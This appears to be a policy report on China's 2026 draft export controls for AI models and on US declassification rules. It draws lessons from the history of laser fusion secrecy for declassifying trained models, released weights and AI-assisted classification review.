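The government restricts commercial AI mainly through the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. A company may not export a prohibited technology and needs a license to export a restricted one. The catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law rather than the secrecy law, so companies can usually share a listed technology freely within China.

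Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the app's US assets to an American company (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). The entry covered the technology that recommends content to each user, the part of TikTok a buyer would find hardest to replace. ByteDance now needed a license to hand it over, which gave the Chinese government a say in any sale that included it. Officials did not need to classify the algorithm or take ownership of it.

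The measures since then have very different legal standing. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Licenses for exporting recommendation algorithms | On the catalogue since 2020 |
| Registration before exporting 23 further AI technologies | In force since October 16, 2026 |
| Licenses for certain robots and their software | Adopted, effective December 29, 2026 |
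| Bans or licenses for the 23 AI technologies | Proposed; comments closed November 15, 2026 |
| Government approval of Moonshot AI's foreign funding | Reported order to one company |
| Limits on foreigners' access to the best models | Reported discussion |
| National security penalties for leaking AI technology | Reported discussion |
| An AI security law | Proposal by legal scholars |

The robot export rules cover software for training the AI models of walking robots, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026).

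### The October 2026 draft

On October 16, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The AI entries consist of six proposed bans and 17 proposed license requirements, according to *技术出口目录修订* (2026) by Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a law firm founded in Beijing. On December 3, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the whole package as a proposal.

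For the most advanced large models, the draft would require a license to export the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training or use more efficient. The draft covers much more of a project than the US rule of January 2025, which controlled only weights.

A model would qualify if it met any one of three conditions, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines in detail:

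- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this figure by October 20, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or another measure.

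The size condition suits Chinese models better than the computing condition does. Many of them have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small part of the model for each word. Xing4.1-Preview, from state-owned China Telecom, has 285 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion at a time. Such a model takes less computation to train than its size suggests. But a company chooses how many parameters its model has, so it could stay just below two trillion to avoid the rule.

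The ranking condition is vaguer because testers often rank the same models differently, and the draft does not specify whose ranking counts. A fairly weak model could qualify because many people use it.

Other entries depend on the training data. The draft would ban the export of models trained on China's "core data" and require licenses for those trained on "important data," which regulators define broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that a company may need a license even if it sends only the weights abroad and the data stays in China. Important data has two exceptions. The first covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The second applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data, the model does not reproduce it in its output, and the company meets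 two further conditions on security and technical benefit.

The Pentagon has a similar problem with models trained on secret reports, since in both cases the sensitivity of the data passes to the weights. The Chinese draft at least sets a numerical limit below which the weights might not become sensitive. The limit is crude, however, because one sensitive document can matter more than a thousand routine ones.

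Some of the proposed bans are based on what the AI is used for rather than how it is designed. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists bans on AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and on powerful agents for defense or core government systems. AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would instead need a license, presumably because defenders use it too.

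### What the draft would leave free

Using a Chinese model remotely would not count as an export. In answers to reporters (2026), the Ministry of Commerce explained that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreigner who uses the model through a website, an app or a programming interface does not receive the technology. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position in its June order against Anthropic.

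Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers or publishing its weights would count as an export. However, the ministry promised to license open-source releases automatically, so companies could publish almost as soon as they reported a release. The rules would not cover technology that is already public.

Under these exceptions, a company might face a full review if it wanted to license its private weights to one foreign customer, but it would get an automatic license to publish the same weights for anyone to download, including that customer. The draft would therefore do little to stop companies from sharing what they are willing to publish. It would have more effect on unreleased models, private training methods and sales of whole companies.

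That could change if officials stopped granting the licenses automatically. According to Akin, the government has not released all the details of the exceptions, and the scope of the controls and the registration requirement is still unsettled.

The registration requirement already gives officials information they did not have before. A company must register if it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is listed, and they must also register exports they had begun but not finished by October 16. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a system.

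Within a week, a social media account of the state broadcaster reported that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing (carried by IT之家 in *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*). The report suggests that registration was not an obstacle for these two companies, although the broadcaster had an obvious interest in showing that the system worked.

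### Investors, access and travel

Before October, the government relied more on individual decisions to control AI companies. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a startup that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. In April 2026 China's planning agency ordered the companies to undo the $2 billion deal, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*. The registration rule for companies that come under foreign control would apply to a similar deal much earlier, and if the draft takes effect, the buyer might need an export license for the technology.

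According to a column in Business Standard, officials also told Moonshot to get government approval before accepting foreign venture capital. A large investor may get a board seat or a right to inspect a company's technology, though investors do not necessarily learn how the company trains its models.

In July, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the commerce ministry had spent a month discussing further limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The talks covered closed and open models, including some not yet released. Officials also discussed limiting who may invest in startups and making the theft or unauthorized disclosure of AI technology an offense under national security law.

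The October draft adopted only part of this. It would control transfers of the best models but still let foreigners use them remotely. The ministry may have dropped the idea of restricting access, or may still be considering it. The Business Standard column also describes a meeting of legal scholars to plan an AI security law. China has no such law now, but one might let the government keep a frontier model inside the country or withhold it from the public entirely.

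The evidence on travel also comes from both law and press reports. Under the 2024 secrecy law, people whose jobs involve state secrets need official approval to leave the country. After they quit, rules restrict their travel and new employment during a cooling-off period. These restrictions depend on whether a person's job involves state secrets, so they do not automatically apply to an AI engineer at a private laboratory.

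In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Neither measure shows that the government has classified these people's work, but limiting travel can protect know-how that export licenses don't cover.

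### What Chinese companies publish

Most leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, release the weights of many of their models. Anyone who downloads the weights can also see the architecture. ChinaTalk notes that these companies generally keep private the training data, the software that prepares it, and the training code. Outsiders can therefore run and modify a model but cannot reproduce it from scratch.

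The companies often publish technical papers too. China Telecom published the weights of Xing4.1-Preview. It also published a paper disclosing that it had trained the model on 8,192 Huawei chips, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). The model has 45 layers and 256 specialized parts, or experts, of which eight work at a time, according to *陸國產替代加速度* (2026) on the Taiwanese newspaper site udn. A wide, shallow arrangement trained about 10 percent faster than a narrow, deep one. An official could name a finding like this as a secrecy point, but China Telecom, a state-owned company, let others report it.

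DeepSeek went further on December 1, when it published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run models efficiently on Huawei chips. *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, describes the release as the version DeepSeek uses for its own service. The October draft includes methods for running large models faster. According to ChinaTalk, companies have a reason to publish such work before the final rules appear, but the ministry probably approved of DeepInfer.

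Under the 2015 provisions, officials can never classify something that has already been published, such as a model's architecture. That leaves mostly the data, training code, unreleased models and staff know-how that companies already keep private.

### The case for and against closing

Publishing their models has helped Chinese companies win users abroad who might not trust a model they could not inspect. It also lets outside developers improve and adapt the models, and publishing software for Huawei's chips may encourage more people to use the chips. But companies lose revenue because customers can run a published model without paying them. President Xi Jinping called for more open source and sharing at the 2026 World AI Conference, and the commerce ministry used similar language when it defended the October draft.

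The argument for keeping technology closed is partly about ownership. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, Xi said that protecting intellectual property affects national security. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* argue that China used to depend on foreign technology but now exports its own, so it needs to keep core technologies from leaving. This reasoning applies less well to a model that its developer has already published.

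The ministry also warned that criminals or hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against infrastructure and government systems. According to Mint, officials worried that Anthropic's Mythos could find software flaws that others might use against China. That is a reason to improve China's defenses and perhaps to restrict Chinese models with similar abilities, but keeping ordinary Chinese models in the country would not protect it from an American model.

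The Business Standard columnist suggests that Beijing's interest in restrictions may reflect genuine security fears, since closing China's cheap models would sacrifice some of the economic influence they have been building. The October draft weakens this argument because it would preserve open releases and remote use, the main sources of that influence. Ryan Etzcorn of the consulting firm Ankura, quoted by The Straits Times, sees the draft as a signal that Beijing will protect industries in which it has a growing advantage.

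Foreign users of Chinese models may have to plan for less openness in any case. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that Indian companies building on these models cannot be sure of getting future versions. They could keep using weights they have already downloaded, but those would gradually become outdated.

Larger models will also bring more releases under the rules. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters, above the draft's limit of two trillion. If the final rules keep that limit, Alibaba would need a license to publish the weights of each of these models, even if the ministry granted every license automatically.

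## How technical secrets are declassified

In China, the level of a technical secret normally determines how long it stays classified. In the United States, the official who classifies something chooses the end date, and several other procedures can make that date earlier or later. These procedures work best for a secret that people can remove from a document and that a rival will need years to match. AI secrets often meet neither condition. From the 1970s to the 1990s, officials had some of the same trouble with laser fusion, a possible energy source that has a lot in common with the hydrogen bomb.

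### The American rules

Under Executive Order 13526, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, information stays secret for 10 years if officials can't settle on an earlier date or event for declassification, or for up to 25 years if it is sensitive enough. Officials must declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standards for secrecy, even if that period hasn't ended. In exceptional cases, an agency head may also release information that still meets the standards if the public interest outweighs the likely damage.

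A separate rule covers old records of permanent historical value. They lose their classification on December 31 of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. An agency head may exempt specific information on nine grounds, if its release "should clearly and demonstrably be expected" to cause one of the listed harms. Several of the grounds could apply to AI:

- It would make an intelligence method less effective.
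- It would help someone to develop weapons of mass destruction.
- It would impair American code-making or code-breaking.
- It would impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in a US weapon system.
- It would reveal current vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security.

Most exempted records are declassified after 50 years. The main exceptions are records that would reveal human sources or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, and a government appeals panel can approve other exceptions.

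Anyone who can describe a document well enough for the agency to find it may ask for a review before the deadline, although the agency can decline if it reviewed the same information in the past two years. A person who is refused can appeal to the panel. According to ISOO, the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had not acted in time. Under new procedures, the panel can send such cases back to the agencies and use one decision to settle many similar appeals.

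Many files contain secrets from several agencies, and each agency reviews its own. Lauren Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that referring files to each agency has delayed releases by decades. She wants the National Archives to have the power to declassify other agencies' records.

Declassification can also be a quick political decision. In July 2026 President Trump said Bill Pulte, the acting director of national intelligence, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. A former official feared that this could expose hacking methods and put lives at risk (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*).

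Reclassifying information that an agency has properly declassified and released is much harder. The agency head must approve the reclassification of each document in writing and find that secrecy would prevent significant damage. The agency must also be able to reasonably recover the information "without bringing undue attention" to it.

The 25-year rule does not apply to nuclear weapons information classified as Restricted Data. Its classification has no end date and lasts until an official decides that the information can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions* (2002) lists more than half a century of these decisions. It distinguishes information from documents. Once officials declassify a fact, anyone reviewing a document that contains it can leave it in. One decision can therefore open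 parts of many documents, or have little effect if everything around the fact is still secret.

### Why laser fusion was secret

In laser fusion, laser beams compress a tiny pellet of heavy hydrogen until its atoms fuse and release energy. The beams can strike the pellet directly, or enter a small hollow chamber and heat its walls, which give off x-rays that compress the pellet evenly. The second method resembles a hydrogen bomb, in which x-rays from an atomic bomb compress a separate supply of fusion fuel. This principle, called radiation implosion, was the main secret in Howard Morland's 1979 article for *The Progressive*.

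The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, began a secret laser fusion program in 1963. The Atomic Energy Commission tried to separate civil research from weapons research. In July 1970, its *Classification Bulletin WNP-35* left the confinement of hot gas by magnetic fields open but classified work aimed at a pure fusion explosion. That December, *Classification Bulletin WNP-36* described the aim as a "safe, quantitative boundary" between the conditions in a bomb and those in controlled fusion. It also classified the technique of starting a laser pulse gently and strengthening it as the pressure inside the pellet grows.

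That secret lasted less than two years after the bulletin. The magazine Science for the People reported that by 1968 Soviet and French laser research was more advanced than American, and that the government declassified parts of the field by 1971 to encourage more work. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Inverse that the government also released some of Livermore's earliest work because Keith Brueckner, a former weapons physicist in private business, began filing patents on laser fusion. A 1973 article in Physics Today noted that nearly all calculations of how lasers compress a pellet had been secret until recently. Officials still withheld information about the use of x-rays.

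### Rudakov's lectures

In 1976 the Soviet physicist Leonid Rudakov revealed the x-ray idea on a visit to the United States. His group at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow used electron beams instead of lasers, and Physics Today's *Sandia and Kurchatov groups claim electron‐beam fusion* (1977) describes similar work at Sandia Laboratories in New Mexico. Rudakov told audiences without security clearances that his pellet turned the beam's energy into x-rays, which then compressed the fuel.

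*The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002) includes letters that quote two magazine reports from the time. *Laser Focus* described the pellet in September 1976, and *Science* reported in October that officials in Washington had telephoned each laboratory after Rudakov left, urging staff to keep the talk quiet and say nothing about its importance. American scientists were now forbidden to discuss an idea that Rudakov, a Soviet scientist, had explained to them, but the calls could not achieve much because a Soviet journal had published his paper in August.

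Scientists in other countries soon showed that they understood it. A 1977 report from Osaka University cited Rudakov's paper and worked through the physics. In Germany that year, Richard Sigel of the Max Planck Institute explained to Ray Kidder, a visiting Livermore physicist, how laser light would enter a cavity through holes and turn into x-rays, which would compress the fuel. Sigel knew that the Americans classified this approach and asked whether his own program should pursue or avoid it. Kidder said he could not comment.

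Livermore's classification officer, Arthur Thomas, reported the conversation to Washington. He wrote that the Germans seemed to be following a "gentlemen's agreement" to keep their speculations private, but would publish once they had results. He saw no obvious solution, but doubted that the government should wait to admit that it knew the idea until others were experimenting openly.

### Partial releases from 1972 to 1993

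The Department of Energy acknowledged the x-ray principle in 1979, then released the details slowly.

| Year | What scientists could now discuss | What officials still withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Compressing a pellet of one material with a laser, and shaping the pulse | Pellets with several layers |
| 1974 | Pellets with several layers | The use of x-rays |
| 1979 | The fact that some targets use trapped radiation to compress separate fuel | How such targets are built |
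| 1988 | The fact that beams can enter a hollow chamber through holes | Any further explanation |
| 1990 | The number of holes, simple shapes, typical sizes, and sketches without dimensions | Exact designs and most results for larger pellets |
| 1993 | Nearly everything about laboratory-scale targets | Targets that imitate weapons, and most results from secret computer programs |

American scientists could not publicly mention holes in the chamber until 11 years after Sigel had described them to Kidder.

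Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced the 1993 release on December 7. It covered much more than fusion, and in *Openness*, O'Leary (1993) called it the largest declassification in the department's history. For laser fusion, officials again set numerical limits. They declassified most research on chambers that reach up to 350 electronvolts (about four million degrees Celsius), and on pellets under a centimeter across that absorb less than 10 megajoules. Later, in *Declassification Determination*, department official Moury declassified the results that one of Livermore's secret computer programs produces for unclassified targets, but not the program itself.

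Foreign publication is the best-documented reason for these decisions. According to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994), the department noted that researchers abroad were publishing work that often duplicated earlier, secret American results. But foreign publication alone doesn't explain the timing, since it could have led to the release years earlier. The end of the Cold War and O'Leary's wider policy of openness also mattered.

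Another reason for declassification was that secrecy held back civil research. Kidder argued in 1979 that declassifying radiation implosion would speed up progress toward fusion energy. The physicist Hans Bethe, who supported the government in the *Progressive* case, replied that the groups at Livermore and Los Alamos were strong enough to succeed without outside help. The 1993 release explicitly covered information relevant to energy.

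Officials may also have wanted to make recruitment easier, since a scientist who can't publish has less reason to join a laboratory. There is little evidence for this motive. Kidder did not list it among his reasons for release, and it is not among the reasons given in Physics Today's report of the announcement.

Bethe worried mainly that countries such as South Africa and Argentina would learn how to build a hydrogen bomb. He pointed out that France, even with excellent scientists, had needed about ten years to go from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. Kidder answered that the delay could have had other causes and that the French had not had Rudakov's disclosure. In his last note, Bethe conceded that two of the published articles Kidder had sent him supported Kidder's case, but he still disagreed about the French.

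Later events mostly support Kidder's view. In *From classified to commonplace*, Wellerstein finds that no other country developed hydrogen bombs during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. Obtaining materials, testing, and gaining experience with atomic bombs were bigger obstacles than learning the idea. The secret may still have had value in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union and Britain already had atomic bombs and were working on hydrogen bombs.

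The National Academies later recommended that the department build "high fences around narrow areas" and make those who want continued secrecy prove their case. They also said the benefits of secrecy should clearly outweigh its drawbacks, a comparison that the Pentagon's manual for classification guides doesn't require.

### Short leads and long secrets

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the rate RAND uses, an algorithm that halves the computation needed for training gives its owner a lead of less than eight months. The default classification period of 10 years is about 16 times as long. For most of that period, secrecy would no longer keep rivals behind, but it would still stop American researchers outside the project from using or improving the method.

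Officials can partly avoid this mismatch because the default applies only when they can't choose an earlier date or event for declassification. In the invented Lantern project, the Navy's new architecture component is secret until December 2036, but the official could have added "or when someone outside the government publishes an equivalent." Officials must also release information once it stops meeting the standards for classification, but someone has to notice that it has. The Pentagon rarely reviews its classification guides, and its 2022 review hardly changed how long information stays secret.

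An end date tied to publication can also give information away. If the Navy declassified its component the week after a Chinese laboratory published a similar design, it would confirm that the Chinese design worked. Kidder made the same complaint about the *Progressive* case, in which the government confirmed the accuracy of Morland's article through its own court statements. Officials could reduce the problem by waiting a few months or by releasing several methods together.

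Some AI secrets also deserve long protection. The transformer was still in use nine years after its publication, so a design of that importance might give an advantage for much longer than the averages suggest, if nobody else found it. A model's use against a particular country may stay sensitive after its techniques are all obsolete. RAND's researchers treat shelf life as a property of each insight, which is a better basis for a declassification date than a single default.

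### Models that nobody can redact

The Energy Department declassifies one fact at a time, which works only if officials can delete the remaining secrets from a document. Nobody can reliably delete secrets from a model trained on secret data, because each document influences many weights. If officials declassified 99 of every 100 reports in the training data, they could publish those reports but still could not safely publish the model.

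The executive order has no special rule for trained models. It lets an agency delay automatic declassification by up to five years for media that are difficult or expensive to review, but the extra time would not help the agency separate the secrets in a model. If an agency decides that a model has no permanent historical value, the automatic declassification deadline would not apply, and the agency could eventually destroy the model.

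This matters less if the agency keeps good records of the training data. It can release the documents and the training method separately, or train a new model on only the declassified documents. Few people would want to use a 25-year-old model anyway. Historians might, because it could show what advice officials had received. But the saved questions and answers would be better evidence, and reviewers can redact those like any other text.

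Engineers can make later release easier by storing what a model learns from secret data in a separate file, as described for the Pentagon's training plan. If the agency owned the model, it could then publish everything except that file. Before a model is released, testers can also try to make it reveal secrets. If any attempt succeeds, the model is unsafe to publish, but it could still reveal secrets later even if every attempt fails.

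### Releases that nobody can take back

Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, an agency can't recover them, so it can't meet the order's conditions for reclassification. The agency could remove its own copy and ask others to do the same, but the request would draw the attention that the rule is meant to prevent.

Model weights, like published papers, cannot be recalled once released, and officials released laser fusion research despite this. But weights are ready to use. Someone who read about radiation implosion still needed an atomic bomb to apply it, whereas someone who downloads a powerful model needs only enough chips to run it, and can train away its safeguards. This is a good reason to test weights carefully before release, but a weak one for keeping old weights secret indefinitely, since the danger falls once better models are public.

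Officials could release a model in stages, as they did with laser fusion. They could disclose its existence first, then its general design, its test results and finally its weights. They could also offer remote access, which they can switch off. Each stage would give rivals some clues, and a cautious approach can take a long time. The 1990 decision on laser fusion still separated pellets by size and listed which measurements scientists could mention for each group.

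### Secrets that others find again

GCHQ's discovery of public-key encryption stayed secret for decades, although academics found the same methods within a few years. If AI speeds up such rediscoveries, fewer secrets will be worth keeping until their scheduled declassification dates.

Some evidence suggests that AI might rediscover classified secrets. In 2026 a Claude model worked out how the NSA had produced its elliptic-curve seeds, and OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in established encryption. Neither case is a confirmed rediscovery of a classified secret, because the government may have lost the explanation for the seeds and may not have known about the weaknesses.

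Laser fusion is also weaker evidence of rediscovery than it first appears. Brueckner already knew about radiation implosion when he began his fusion work, according to an interview summary from the American Institute of Physics. The Osaka researchers cited Rudakov, and Kidder thought Sigel's knowledge probably came from Rudakov too. Foreign scientists could also tell that a subject was worth studying just from learning that the Americans had classified it.

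It will be difficult to show that an AI system has never seen a secret, because its training data may include leaks or hints. One fair test would be to train a model only on text from before 1970 and ask it to work out how to send secret messages without a shared key. Success would suggest a model can find the solution GCHQ kept secret without help from later publications. However, a model trained on so little text might be too weak to represent what today's systems can do.

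Under the executive order, information doesn't automatically lose its classification when someone else rediscovers it. Officials must still describe the damage that disclosure would cause, which is harder when a rival already has the information. Bethe replied that secrecy can be one of several defenses, because a weaker country may not rediscover a secret even if a leading one does. That argument is stronger for a method that needs rare expertise than for one that any laboratory could get by asking a widely available model.

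### Software that helps with review

Agencies have far more classified documents than their staff can review. In an August 2026 notice, the Air Force put the Pentagon's backlog at about 140 million printed pages, ExecutiveGov reported. Several projects are testing whether software can do some of the reviewing.

In June 2024 a Pentagon official, J.D. Smith, said that a study with the University of Maryland had proved the concept. Smith said that earlier software had trouble with context, such as whether "kiloton" referred to grain or to a nuclear weapon, but that newer language software could learn the difference and apply agencies' rules. Federal News Network reported that the team planned to write a "playbook" for other agencies, but it gave no error rate for the study.

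In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (2025), Gelbard and Hamilton of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory trained several kinds of model on declassified government documents to predict each document's original secrecy level. They had to deal with scanning errors and with leftover classification markings that would have given away the answer. The best-performing type identified just over 70 percent of the Top Secret documents. Its average score across the levels, which counts both missed documents and false alarms, was 0.75 out of 1. Older methods had similar overall accuracy but missed more of the Top Secret documents.

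Those results are good enough to help sort documents, but not to release them without human review. If one in every hundred of the Pentagon's 140 million pages held a Top Secret passage and the software missed three in ten of those pages, it would wrongly pass 420,000 pages. Gelbard and Hamilton also warn that they had little training data and that some of the human labels may be wrong.

The Pentagon's Automated Classification Management Environment is also supposed to help with declassification, but it is still in an early trial, so its usefulness for reviewing old secrets is unknown.

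Deciding whether a secret still matters is a different task from predicting an old classification level. It requires a reviewer to know what other countries have published and what a rival could do with the information. Software could help by searching foreign journals or by finding every document that contains a newly declassified fact. Gelbard and Hamilton suggest giving models the official classification rules to consult, which would help only if the rules were up to date. Software that followed the American rules of 1987 would have withheld any mention of holes in a fusion chamber, ten years after Thomas told Washington that German physicists knew about them.
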